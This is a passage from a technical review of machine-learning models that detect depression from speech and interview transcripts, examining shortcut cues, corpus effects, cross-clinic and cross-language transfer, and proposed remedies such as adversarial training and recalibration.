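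Audio-only models that processed the zeros reached a concordance correlation of about 0.2 with the true PHQ-8 scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models that excluded the zeros reached 0.002, and a formula that used only the number of utterances reached 0.14. Some published audio results on this corpus may therefore measure little more than how long people talked. Length could be related to depression because follow-up questions make an interview longer, in which case the models would again be relying on the interviewer's questions, though indirectly.

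The researchers then swapped one input at a time between participants to see which inputs their full model used. Swapping the transcripts changed between 81% and 82% of the predictions, swapping the video changed 5%, and swapping the audio changed none. The voice may still contain useful information, since their audio input was only a set of averages for each utterance.

The sound of the recording is another possible cue. *All I Hear is Noise* describes an Alzheimer's corpus in which a classifier was nearly 100% accurate using only the silent parts of the recordings, presumably because patients and healthy volunteers were recorded under different conditions. The paper applies the same test to E-DAIC, using the silences, the whole recording, and the first second, which contains no detectable speech in 84% of the interviews. With wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, all three gave a weighted F1 (the average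 of each class's F1, weighted by class size) of 0.74.

This resembles the Alzheimer's result, but the evidence is much weaker. Because 76% of the participants were not depressed, labelling everyone as not depressed would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Silence scored 0.66 and 0.67 with the two other sets of features, so it may have been useless. The test group had only about 55 people. In five of the six comparisons on E-DAIC, the scores for the first second and the whole recording agree to two decimal places, which is odd for such different inputs and could be due to a processing error.

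### Which dataset a person came from

Depression corpora are small, which is a reason to pool several of them. However, the share of depressed people varies from one corpus to another, so a model that can tell where a recording came from can use that share to guess whether the speaker is depressed. The Garmin study of students and outpatients had this problem.

Polak and colleagues worked out how far such guessing can go. Their imaginary rule ignores the speech and gives everyone in a corpus the same score, namely the share of people in that corpus who are depressed. If a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, the AUC of this rule is

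AUC = [Σ PⱼNₖ (where pⱼ > pₖ) + ½ Σ PⱼNₖ (where pⱼ = pₖ)] / (P × N)

Here pⱼ is the share of people in corpus *j* who are depressed, Pⱼ is the number of depressed people in it, Nₖ is the number of well people in corpus *k*, and P and N are the totals across all corpora. Two people from the same corpus always tie.

Suppose two corpora each have 100 people, of whom 50 are depressed in corpus A and 10 in corpus B. Together they have 60 depressed people and 140 well ones, which makes 8,400 pairs of one depressed and one well person.

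| Ill person from | Well person from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 4,500 |
| A | A | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 1,250 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| B | A | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 |
| All | All | 8,400 | 6,200 |

Flagging everyone in corpus A and nobody in corpus B, without using any audio, would give an AUC of 6,200 / 8,400 = 0.738 and a Youden's J of 0.48. That J is slightly higher than the 0.42 to 0.45 that models achieved in the most careful tests on new speakers.

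The real data came from 590 speakers from all of EATD, parts of DAIC-WOZ and ANDROIDS, and the two MPDD groups. The share of depressed people ranged from 11% to 52%, and the formula gives an AUC of 0.697.

This matters only if a model can recognise the corpus, which turned out to be easy. Using either the 88 eGeMAPS features or the representations from any one of five pretrained networks, a simple classifier identified the right corpus for 97.5% to 99.8% of speakers. Always guessing the largest corpus would have been right for 27.5%. The corpora are in three languages, and some people read aloud while others answered questions, so the classifier had many cues to use.

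They then trained depression models on the pooled data, with no speaker in both the training and test sets. The AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, and only one of the six beat the 0.697 that came from knowing only which corpus a recording was from. When they held out a whole corpus for testing, the AUCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, no better than guessing.

Some of that drop must come from the change of language and task, so Polak and colleagues ran two experiments to isolate the effect of the unequal shares of depressed people. In the first, they shuffled the depression labels within each corpus, which removed any real link between voice and depression but kept each corpus's share the same. The models should then have done better on the pooled test than on the held-out test only if they were using which corpus a recording came from. The pooled test's advantage was 0.003 with only the three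 Chinese groups, whose shares are similar, 0.023 with DAIC-WOZ added, and 0.060 with ANDROIDS added as well.

In the second, they removed people until 19% of every corpus was depressed, which lowered the AUC of the corpus-only rule to 0.501. The gap between the pooled and held-out results fell from 0.206 to 0.023 for the network WavLM and from 0.113 to −0.032 for eGeMAPS. The gap hardly changed when they removed about as many people but kept each corpus's share of depressed people the same.

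The direction of the effect is clear, but the two experiments suggest very different sizes. After shuffling, the corpus accounted for about 0.06 of AUC, while equalising the shares of depressed speakers lowered AUC by 0.15 to 0.18. The second figure may be too high. To bring ANDROIDS down from 52% to 19%, the researchers had to drop about 45 of its 58 depressed speakers, more than a quarter of all the depressed people in the study. If those speakers were unusually easy to identify as depressed by voice, dropping them would have lowered the pooled score regardless of the shortcut. The control removed people in proportion from every corpus, so it doesn't rule this out.

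### Talk about symptoms

Models that use transcripts rely heavily on passages in which people describe symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to rate short passages of the E-DAIC interviews from 0 (nothing related to depression) to 3 (strong, direct statements about the speaker's own symptoms). They then ran their depression models separately on each person's symptom-heavy and symptom-light passages. The text model's probability of depression was on average 0.42 higher for a person's symptom-heavy passages than for their symptom-light ones, while the audio model's was 0.004 lower.

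The flat audio result is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose the passages by their words, so there was no particular reason for the voice to differ between them. A model that had learned almost nothing from the voice would also give a flat result.

Results for single symptoms fit this pattern. Tang and colleagues' model estimates how closely each PHQ-8 item follows a person's overall severity. Feelings of failure and depressed mood, which people readily put into words, followed it most closely. Tiredness and slowed or restless movement followed it least, even though slowing is the symptom that is supposed to make depression audible. In practice, the model relied almost entirely on the transcript.

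Whether relying on symptom talk is a flaw depends on what the model is for. Ishikawa and Duke say the signal is "not necessarily invalid", because sleep, mood and suicidal thoughts are what a clinician wants to hear about. Most of the DSM criteria for depression are also things only the patient can report. Symptom talk is a better cue than Ellie's follow-up questions because it should mean much the same thing in another clinic.

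A person's interview answers can contain almost the same information as the depression label a model is meant to predict. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* with 110 people recruited at a university. Each person had a life-history interview about study, relationships, health and plans, then answered ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression. The score to predict was the number of yes answers. The researchers gave language models the transcript of either the life-history interview or the symptom questions and asked which symptoms the person had.

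| Correlation of GPT-4 Turbo's estimate with | From the symptom questions | From the life history |
|---|---|---|
| Number of symptoms in the interview | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| The person's own PHQ-9 score | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The model mostly counted "yes" answers to the symptom questions, and the 0.90 measures how well it agreed with the human scorer. Its advantage disappeared when both estimates were compared with a separate questionnaire. A high score on clinical interviews can therefore show that a model would make a good second rater without showing that it could detect depression in other conversations.

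The life-history result is encouraging despite the lower number, because GPT-4 Turbo's estimate from a general conversation agreed with the interview about as well as a standard questionnaire did. The participants' own PHQ-9 scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the interview. The life history included some questions about symptoms, covering sleep, appetite and mental health, but leaving sleep out of the score lowered the correlation by only about 0.04. With 110 people, most of them probably students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.69.

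Models can also mistake talk of past symptoms for current illness. In *DepressLLM*, psychiatrists noticed that many of the false alarms in the life histories came from people describing distress that was over or a family history of mental illness. Ellie's questions about past diagnoses can lead to the same mistake. The models in *DepressLLM* also missed symptoms that people didn't mention. One participant described eating healthily and not being picky, but later reported a change in appetite in the structured interview.

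## What happens when a speech model meets another clinic, language or group?

A model that relies on a shortcut such as Ellie's follow-up questions in the DAIC interviews should lose accuracy on recordings that lack it. But a new dataset usually changes the microphone, the questions, the definition of depression and the patients all at once, so the cause of a drop is hard to identify. Tests that change the fewest of these are the easiest to interpret.

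### From Aachen to Oldenburg

Menne and colleagues changed little besides the clinic. They trained models on 44 patients with major depression and 52 healthy volunteers in Aachen, then tested them on 20 patients and 19 volunteers in Oldenburg. Everyone spoke German, and clinicians at both sites diagnosed patients using DSM criteria. Participants followed recorded instructions played on a tablet to describe a positive and a negative event from their lives.

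The speech model had an AUC of 0.63 in Oldenburg (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.75). The same group had earlier reported 0.93 from the Aachen recordings alone, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 0.93 came from a support vector machine with 10 features, tested by leave-one-out cross-validation, and the 0.63 came from a decision tree with 20. The researchers also tried five kinds of algorithm for each set of inputs and reported the one with the best AUC. If they compared the algorithms on the Oldenburg data, 0.63 slightly overstates the model's performance.

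The counts in this table follow from the sensitivities and specificities in the paper.

| Model trained in Aachen | Oldenburg patients flagged (of 20) | Oldenburg volunteers cleared (of 19) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 19 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Speech, adjusted for age and education | 13 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Age, sex and education only | 13 | 14 | 0.67 |
| BDI-II questionnaire | 11 | 19 | 0.82 |
| BDI-II and speech | 14 | 16 | 0.83 |

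The speech model found almost every patient because it flagged 32 of the 39 people. A model that used only age, sex and education did slightly better. Patients at both clinics had about two years less education than the volunteers, and that difference carried over from one city to the other more reliably than the differences in voice. Adding speech to the questionnaire found three more patients but wrongly flagged three more volunteers, so the questionnaire classified 30 people correctly with or without speech.

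Oldenburg was also a harder test. Its patients averaged 16.5 on the BDI-II, compared with 26.4 in Aachen, and the questionnaire missed nine of the 20 patients. Some of the lost accuracy probably reflects patients who had few symptoms when they were recorded, which would lower any model's accuracy.

Several of the researchers work for ki:elements, the speech-analysis company whose software computed the features, so they had a commercial reason to hope for a better result.

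### Which features held up?

Menne and colleagues conclude that timing and spectral features are fairly robust, while jitter and shimmer (tiny irregularities in vocal fold vibration) are not. Their figures support the conclusion about jitter and shimmer better than the one about timing and spectral features.

| Average value | Aachen volunteers | Aachen patients | Oldenburg volunteers | Oldenburg patients |
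|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimmer, negative story | 12.7 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| Jitter, negative story | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| First MFCC, positive story | 85 | 102 | 105 | 102 |

Patients had more shimmer and jitter than volunteers in Aachen, but less in Oldenburg. A model that learned in Aachen to treat high values as a sign of depression would flag healthy people in Oldenburg, and the speech model wrongly flagged 13 of the 19 healthy people there.

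The researchers attribute the reversal to recording conditions. Aachen used an iPad and Oldenburg a Samsung tablet, and neither site controlled the distance between mouth and microphone. But the patients had the same average shimmer in both cities, and only the healthy volunteers differed. A different tablet should have changed shimmer in both groups. The Oldenburg volunteers were also much older, at 42 on average compared with 26, but the analysis adjusted for age. The cause of the reversal is still unclear.

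The first MFCC, a spectral feature that the paper lists as robust, has the same problem. Compared with volunteers, it was much higher in Aachen patients but slightly lower in Oldenburg patients. It was significant in the combined analysis because 96 of the 135 participants were from Aachen. The third MFCC was more consistent between the two clinics.

The most consistent difference was how much people talked. Patients spent an average of 81 seconds on the negative story, compared with 31 seconds for volunteers, and used more than twice as many words. They also paused more often and for longer in total, but mainly because their stories were longer. Based on the averages, pauses took up about 58% of the patients' recordings and 56% of the volunteers'. Longer stories also explain at least part of the patients' apparently poorer vocabulary, because the share of distinct words falls the longer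 anyone talks.

The link between utterance length and BDI-II score was less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. In Aachen, people with higher scores spoke in longer stretches during the negative story (a correlation of 0.43), but in Oldenburg they spoke in shorter ones (−0.23).

### Two near-perfect systems on other corpora

Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt two public systems that score about 0.95 on their own corpora, then ran them unchanged on other corpora. One system uses text from CMDC, the Chinese interview corpus. It turns each answer into an embedding, uses it to estimate the probability of depression, and averages these probabilities over the interview. Its F1 on CMDC was 0.95 and its AUC was 0.98. No person appeared in both the training and test data.

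On MODMA, another corpus of Chinese interviews, its macro-F1 was 0.265. That figure has a simple explanation. If a model gives everyone the same label, and a share *p* of people really belong in that class, its macro-F1 is

p / (1 + p)

Putting all 36 MODMA people in a class that only 13 belonged to gives a score of 0.265. On the English E-DAIC interviews the system scored 0.238, exactly the score it would get by calling all 275 people depressed when 86 were. The system seems to have put everybody on one side of the cut-off it learned on CMDC, which made the cut-off useless on the other datasets.

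The AUC on MODMA was 0.67, and with 36 people the confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.86. The system may still have ranked people better than chance, in which case a new threshold would recover some accuracy, but the ranking could also be luck.

The other system was trained on Italian interviews from ANDROIDS and combines the outputs of separate audio and text models. Its macro-F1 on ANDROIDS was 0.955. The table gives its AUC on other datasets.

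| Tested on | Language | People | Audio | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | Chinese | 78 | 0.768 | 0.288 | 0.630 |
| PDCH | Chinese | 62 | 0.625 | 0.468 | 0.520 |
| MODMA | Chinese | 36 | 0.482 | 0.378 | 0.425 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 | 0.518 | 0.553 | 0.524 |

We can learn little about text models in general from the text results, because this model relies on a network pretrained to judge sentiment in Italian. Combining it with the audio mostly made the results worse. The audio model did surprisingly well on CMDC but no better than chance on MODMA and E-DAIC. CMDC and MODMA both consist of Chinese interviews, so language can't explain the difference between them. Polak and colleagues found a similar drop when they held out whole corpora, with AUCs of 0.43 to 0.48.

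### Other languages

Researchers have been testing speech models across languages for more than a decade. Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, trained models on German recordings and applied them to conversations between clinicians and patients in hospital for suicide risk, recorded at admission and at release. Some, but not all, of the models gave scores that correlated with a clinician-rated depression scale and tended to put each patient's two recordings in the right order of severity. This was encouraging, but the best features differed between read and spontaneous speech.

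Later work by Kiss and Vicsi predicted BDI scores across German, Hungarian and Italian. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* that the typical error (the root mean square) was about 8 to 10 points in most of those tests. How good that is depends on how much the participants' scores varied. In a group like the one in Aachen, always guessing the average would give a typical error of about 13 points, so 8 to 10 would be a real improvement.

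*Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* is the largest study of speech markers in several languages. It followed 585 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and the Netherlands, who recorded themselves on their phones every two weeks for 18 months. When reading a set text, people with worse symptoms spoke more slowly and quietly, and these effects were consistently stronger than those for pauses. Everyone in the study had a history of major depression, so the results concern severity among patients. The researchers warn that these group-level associations may not help to detect changes in one person.

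Word use varies far more between languages. In *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, Amorese, Cuciniello and colleagues (2025) transcribed 241 people's descriptions of their week, recorded in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia, and counted the words with LIWC.

| Share of words | Not depressed | Depressed | Northern Ireland | Italy | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" words | 4.3% | 5.6% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
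| Positive emotion | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Depressed people used more "I" words than people without depression, as expected, but the difference between countries was about three times as large. Italian verbs show who is acting, so speakers can usually leave the pronoun out. A threshold for "I" words that suited the Northern Irish group would therefore classify most Italians as not depressed, whether or not they were. Age and assessment method also differed between countries, as the Russian participants were students of about 17 who had filled in a questionnaire, while the depressed participants elsewhere were mostly middle-aged and had a diagnosis.

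### Why Mandarin might be different

In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words. The syllable "ma" means "mother" with a high, level tone and "horse" with a tone that dips and rises. English speakers are still easy to understand when their pitch goes flat, but Mandarin speakers have to keep producing the tones. Depression may therefore show less in Mandarin speakers' pitch, and a model trained on English may treat the ordinary rise and fall of Mandarin as a sign of liveliness.

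*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* tested transfer between English and Mandarin in both directions. Two linear classifiers trained on English recordings from E-DAIC each labeled all ten speakers in a small Mandarin test group from MODMA as healthy, though five were depressed. A recurrent network built on a larger version of WavLM flagged all five depressed speakers but also four of the five healthy ones. Linear classifiers trained on Mandarin had F1 scores of 0.41 and 0.42 on English clips, about what they would get by labeling every clip as depressed.

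These results can't show whether depression sounds different in Mandarin, because the models could hardly detect it even after training on Mandarin speech. Linear classifiers trained and tested on MODMA had an AUC of only 0.54, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for English. WavLM had learned from English speech alone, and MODMA had just 31 people for training, which may have contributed to the low score. The Italian audio model's AUC of 0.768 on CMDC suggests that tones don't make transfer impossible.

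Tao and colleagues took a network design that had worked in Italian and trained it again from scratch on Mandarin speakers, with different people in the training and test data. Its F1 on MODMA averaged 84.4% over 50 runs, and the best run reached 89.6%. They report "strong cross-linguistic generalizability" between the two languages, but they didn't test a model trained in one language on speakers of the other. A hospital that wanted to use the method would still need its own labelled recordings. The same paper cites an English-trained model whose accuracy on Mandarin was 48.72%.

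### Sex, age, accent and other illnesses

*ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports better results for women than for men. When people described their past week, the best model correctly classified 33 of 36 women (91.67%) and 27 of 36 men (75%). The abstract's 80% for men comes from a different task, counting from 1 to 10.

*AI may be able to detect depression from your Whatsapp voice notes* (Byford, 2026) reported that the AI could identify women with depression 91.9% of the time, but that number is the AUC. The model found 14 of the 15 depressed women. The accompanying news release called the system a large language model, but the system was a set of seven ordinary classifiers using 68 measurements of sound.

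The most obvious reason for the gap between the sexes is that the training data included 37 depressed women and only eight depressed men. The researchers also suggest that men may hold back emotion when they speak, which would fit the smaller gap on the counting task (84% for women and 80% for men). The gap could also be due to chance, since a difference as large as 33 against 27 would occur about one time in nine if the model were equally accurate for both sexes. The researchers call the comparison underpowered. These accuracies are all probably too high, because the paper describes cut-offs that separate the test groups "as optimally as possible".

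Other evidence suggests that the vocal signs of depression may differ by sex. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* describes a study of 61 elderly Koreans with major depression in which men and women differed in the acoustic features related to the illness. If this holds more widely, adding more men to the training data would help only if the model could also learn separate patterns for them.

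Age changes the voice too, and corpora differ widely in age. Menne and colleagues tried to remove its influence by estimating how each feature varied with age and education in Aachen, then subtracting that effect in Oldenburg. But the Aachen participants were 26 on average and the Oldenburg ones about 40, so the correction had to extrapolate to ages that the Aachen data barely covered. AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.59 after the correction, which could mean that the speech model had been relying on age or that the correction was wrong.

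There is much less evidence on accent. Speaking rate and melody vary between regions, so a model trained in one place could misclassify slow local speech as a symptom. Menne and colleagues name regional dialects as a limitation, and the WhatsApp study drew its speakers mostly from a few Brazilian cities, but neither compared accuracy between accents. Rai and colleagues found that the written signs of depression on Facebook depended on race, which is a reason to make that comparison for speech.

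Illnesses that affect the voice complicate screening because depression is common among people who have them. Most studies avoid the problem by excluding these people. The WhatsApp study excluded smokers, people who snored, and anyone with dementia, a stroke, chronic lung disease or a recent cold.

Multiple sclerosis (MS) can make speech slow and harsh, much as depression can. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) trained models on DAIC-WOZ, an English dataset, and applied them to 50 Swiss German speakers with mild MS who had talked about the weather and a memory. With the full sets of features, the best average of sensitivity and specificity was 73% on English speakers alone and 66% when the test included the MS patients. A model with a single input, an estimate of how positive the person's voice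 sounded, raised these figures to 79% and 74%. The researchers chose that input because it differed between depressed and well people in the English training data.

That modest loss is weak evidence of how well the model detects depression in MS, since only four of the 50 patients were depressed. The reported sensitivities, such as 41% and 65%, are all multiples of one-seventeenth, so the researchers must have pooled those four with the 13 depressed English speakers in the DAIC-WOZ test set. The sensitivity in both combined averages therefore depends mostly on English speakers.

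The study is more informative about false alarms. The model that averaged 66% wrongly flagged seven of the 77 people without depression. Even if all seven had MS, it correctly classified 39 of the 46 MS patients without depression. However, it missed 10 of the 17 depressed people. The model that averaged 74% missed only four, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 77, and the pooled results don't show how many of those 22 had MS. Patients with more severe MS, whose speech is more affected, might be harder to classify.

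### Recording, task, label, language or people?

The effect of the label is the easiest to isolate because researchers can change the label alone. Ishikawa and Duke scored the Chinese text system on PDCH three times, with the cutoff for depression at 8, 17 or 24 points on the clinician's scale. The macro-F1 rose from 0.127 to 0.361 and then 0.446, while the AUC fell from 0.56 to 0.44 and 0.42. All three macro-F1 scores fit a system that called all 62 patients well. Its predictions never changed, and its macro-F1 rose only because a higher cutoff left fewer patients labelled depressed.

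The speaking task can change a classifier's accuracy even when the same people do both tasks. In the WhatsApp study, one classifier's accuracy for women fell from 92% when they described their week to 78% when they counted, while its accuracy for men rose from 75% to 80%. The task can even reverse a marker. Depressed people in the German clinics used more than twice as many words as the volunteers, but those whom Amorese and colleagues recorded used about 11% fewer. The German clinics asked for a one-minute story, while the other study asked people to talk for at least two minutes. Depressed people could both overrun a time limit and struggle to reach a minimum.

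The evidence on recording equipment is weaker. Menne and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which models trained on laboratory-quality speech did worse in everyday conditions. But the WhatsApp volunteers all used their own phones, and the models still did well on the women. None of the studies here recorded the same person on two devices at once, which would be a simple way to measure the effect.

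These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of language, because every change of language also brought a new corpus with new patients. The closest thing to a control is the Chinese text system, which did no better on the Chinese interviews in PDCH (AUC 0.56) than on the English ones in E-DAIC (0.58). Recording bilingual patients telling the same story in both languages would be a much cleaner test.

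Differences between patients are the hardest to separate from other differences between clinics because clinics don't choose patients at random. The Oldenburg patients were older, less depressed and less educated than those in Aachen, and 27% took antidepressants, compared with 68% in Aachen. Menne and colleagues found no significant difference in speech between patients who took medication and those who didn't, but with 20 patients in Oldenburg they could have missed one. Sex differences are easier to isolate because a single clinic can record men and women with the same equipment and questions, though it would need to train its model on far more than eight depressed men.

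## Can models be made to work across populations?

A model can fail in a new clinic because the voices, equipment, language or share of ill people has changed, and researchers have proposed a different remedy for each problem. Most of these remedies have evidence only from the datasets used to develop them.

### Training a model to ignore the speaker

Domain-adversarial training is meant to stop a model from using differences between groups of recordings, called domains. A domain can be a dataset, a clinic or a single person. *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2026) treated each of the 116 people interviewed for the Italian ANDROIDS corpus as a separate domain.

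Their network has a feature extractor, which turns each 30-second clip and its transcript into 1,280 numbers, and two small classifiers that use those numbers. One classifier predicts depression, and the other predicts which training speaker is talking. At each training step, the program calculates how to change every internal number to reduce each classifier's error. These corrections, called gradients, pass backwards from the classifiers into the extractor.

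Between the speaker classifier and the extractor sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes the 1,280 numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients coming back by −λ. Each step therefore changes the extractor's internal numbers, θ, by

−η × (∂L_dep/∂θ − λ × ∂L_spk/∂θ)

Here L_dep and L_spk are the errors of the depression and speaker classifiers, η is a small step size, and λ sets the strength of the reversal. Training adjusts the speaker classifier to reduce its error and the extractor to increase that error. After training, the researchers discard the speaker classifier.

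Accuracy was 93.2% with the reversal layer and 90.7% without it. The gain amounts to about three of the 116 people and was not statistically significant. Confirming a 2.5-point gain would take about 1,250 people if the two versions disagreed on one person in ten. The researchers also chose their audio features, text network and clip length from 36 combinations, whose accuracy ranged from 68% to 90%. If they compared these on the test groups, the final accuracy figure is somewhat inflated.

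*Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* used different people for training and testing, but they all came from the same corpus. The paper lists this as a limitation and leaves cross-dataset tests to future work. Its result therefore applies to new patients in a familiar setting. Learning to ignore differences between speakers in one corpus wouldn't necessarily help with a new microphone or a new set of questions.

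Using speakers as domains also shares a problem with the leakage experiment by Yeh and colleagues, which is that each person has only one label. An extractor that removed all information about the speaker would therefore remove all information about depression, so the method can only work as a partial penalty.

Researchers can instead use broader domains, such as the four in *Towards a Generalizable Speech Marker for Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis* (2025). But if one clinic has a far larger share of depressed patients than another, removing all information about the clinic would again remove some of the signal for depression, so researchers would first need to equalise the shares, as Polak and colleagues did.

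The best test on separate datasets uses data from phones and wearables. *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022) compares many methods on four yearly datasets from one project, two collected before the pandemic and two after it began. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5.

| Method | Same people, later weeks | Dataset left out of training | Same people, another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method within one dataset | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.494 |
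| Ordinary neural network | 0.568 | 0.510 | 0.534 |
| Adversarial, each dataset a domain | 0.526 | 0.514 | 0.482 |
| Adversarial, each person a domain | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.486 |
| Reorder | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.573 |

Adversarial training did no better than chance on a new dataset, whichever kind of domain it used. Reorder, which also trains the network to put shuffled stretches of data back in order, did best, but its score of 0.547 corresponds to a Youden's J of only 0.09. The results in the last column are especially discouraging because those models had trained on the same people in a different year.

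### Aligning languages

Another approach is to bring recordings in two languages into one shared space, so that depressed speakers of English and Mandarin end up close together. CLeaD, the method proposed in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, does this with contrastive learning. It compresses each clip's WavLM embedding into a list of 128 numbers, z. For a clip *i* and another clip *p* with the same label, the training error is

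−ln [exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ)]

The product zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar two clips are, the sum covers all the other clips in the batch, and the constant τ, set to 0.1, sharpens the differences. The error is small when clips with the same label resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, whatever language they are in.

The researchers tested CLeaD on 52 Mandarin speakers from MODMA, leaving out one person at a time. Its F1 for the depressed class was 0.640, compared with 0.622 for the same network without the alignment term. Flagging all 52 people would have scored 0.613, since 23 were depressed. Two simple linear classifiers on the same WavLM embeddings did better than CLeaD, at 0.714 and 0.762. The alignment was also incomplete. A classifier could still tell English clips from Mandarin ones with 84.0% accuracy, down from 89.2%. Always guessing English would be 71.6% accurate.

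CLeaD also needs labelled Mandarin speakers, so it can use a small local dataset more efficiently but doesn't remove the need for one. When the researchers trained it only on English, it had no Mandarin clips to align and detected one of the five depressed speakers in a small test group.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-linguistic depression detection method based on speech data*, report much higher accuracy, 88.7% on DAIC-WOZ and 81.1% on MODMA. Models trained only on English were 21.9 points less accurate on average. Their network aligns the covariances of English and Chinese recordings, so that features rise and fall together in similar ways in both languages. They also reduced the audio to 1,000 samples a second, which keeps only frequencies below 500 Hz. This preserves pitch but removes most of the sound that distinguishes vowels, so it may help by discarding much of what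 differs between the languages.

However, *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* reports that Qin and colleagues split their data by sample rather than by speaker. The 81.1% may therefore partly reflect the model recognising speakers' voices as well as detecting depression.

Matching overall patterns can also fail because a feature that is higher in patients in one language may be lower in patients in another. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alzheimer's Disease Speech Detection*, found this in a related problem. Their English model had an AUC of 0.878 on English speakers and 0.510 on 30 Chinese speakers. Shifting the Chinese features to match the English averages raised the Chinese AUC only to 0.591. Reversing the features whose direction differed raised it to 0.871.

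Wang and Wu say this needs only ten labelled Chinese speakers. But the program drew a new group of ten 500 times from a pool of 70 labelled people and averaged the results, so the final predictions used information from all 70. The confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.72 to 1. The idea still fits the depression data, because shimmer was higher in patients at one of the two German clinics and lower in patients at the other, and adjusting averages could not correct that.

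### Adjusting a model with local data

A clinic can also keep the model as it is and choose a new cut-off for its scores. Staff assess a sample of local patients with the reference standard, run the model on the same people, and pick the cut-off that gives the sensitivity and specificity they want.

Suppose that well people's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and ill people's follow one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if a new microphone adds 1 to everyone's score, or if a new setting shrinks the difference between the groups' averages to a quarter.

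| Setting | Cut-off | Ill people flagged | Well people cleared | Youden's J | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 0.5 | 69% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| New microphone, old cut-off | 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| New microphone, new cut-off | 1.5 | 69% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Smaller difference, best cut-off | 0.125 | 55% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.57 |

A new cut-off can fully correct a shift that changes everyone's score by the same amount, but it can't change the order in which the model ranks people. The Chinese text system that Ishikawa and Duke ran on English interviews had an AUC of 0.58, so even the best cut-off would probably give a Youden's J of only about 0.11.

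Even when a model ranks people well by risk, the number of cases it finds depends heavily on the cut-off. *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification* tested a model on 1,468 new students, 148 of whom were at risk of depression. The model used behavioural and psychosocial information about the students, not their voices, and had an AUC of 0.813. It found 47 of the 148 at the default cut-off and 117 at a cut-off chosen earlier on the development data, but false alarms rose from about 50 to about 410.

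Some clinics want a probability as well as a yes or no. Researchers can recalibrate probabilities with two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing only *a* corrects for a difference in the share of people who are ill. If a model trained on a group in which 46% were depressed moves to one in which 13% are, *a* should be about −1.74, which lowers a predicted probability of 50% to 15%. This assumes that ill people get the same kinds of scores in both groups, and that well people do too. Changing *b* makes predictions more or less extreme. *Development and external validation of a nomogram* reports an *a* of −0.57 and a *b* of 0.67 for a model of depressive symptoms in patients with thyroid eye disease. Together, these values turn a predicted probability of 88% into one of about 68%.

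Researchers should then test the recalibrated model on different patients. *Construction and Validation of a TyG-ALT-Based Diagnostic Risk-Stratification Model*, a study of liver disease, reports that recalibration on 116 patients brought *a* and *b* to exactly 0 and 1, which it calls ideal calibration. Any model gets these values on the patients used to recalibrate it.

The local sample also has to be large enough to estimate what share of depressed people a cut-off catches. Lin's 40 people were enough to bring language models closer to agreement, but in a group like DAIC-WOZ only about 12 of 40 would be depressed. If a cut-off caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 62 depressed people, or roughly 480 patients where 13% are depressed.

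Retraining the model on local patients can correct more problems, including features whose link to the illness is reversed in the new population, but it needs more labelled data. Personal models, the extreme case, are trained on data from one patient's phone or watch and need months of that patient's ratings.

### Collecting more varied data

Existing speech data cover few languages. Of the 25 deep-learning studies reviewed by Liu and colleagues, 17 used English datasets, five Mandarin, two Hungarian and one Thai. Bridge2AI-Voice, the American corpus of specialty-clinic patients, is a deliberate attempt to collect varied recordings. Its goal is 10,000 voices, starting with 306 participants, according to the University of South Florida's *Landmark AI project led by USF Health harnesses voice to diagnose disease*. Bridge2AI's second version has 442 people from five North American sites, and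 the latest has 833.

The project recruits people with several kinds of illness, so a model trained on its data may learn to tell a depressed voice from a hoarse one, which it couldn't learn from healthy volunteers' data. Since March 2026, researchers with institutional approval have also been able to apply for the raw audio, which lets them compute the speech embeddings that could not be computed when Sha and colleagues obtained their null result.

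*Bridge2AI-Voice* includes people with a variety of illnesses, but all its sites are in North America, and according to its data sheet, the second version has unequal numbers of people in each disease category. At the rate of depression in the latest version, 10,000 participants would include about 1,300 who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. That would be enough to compare men with women, but perhaps not to compare depressed patients who have different voice disorders.

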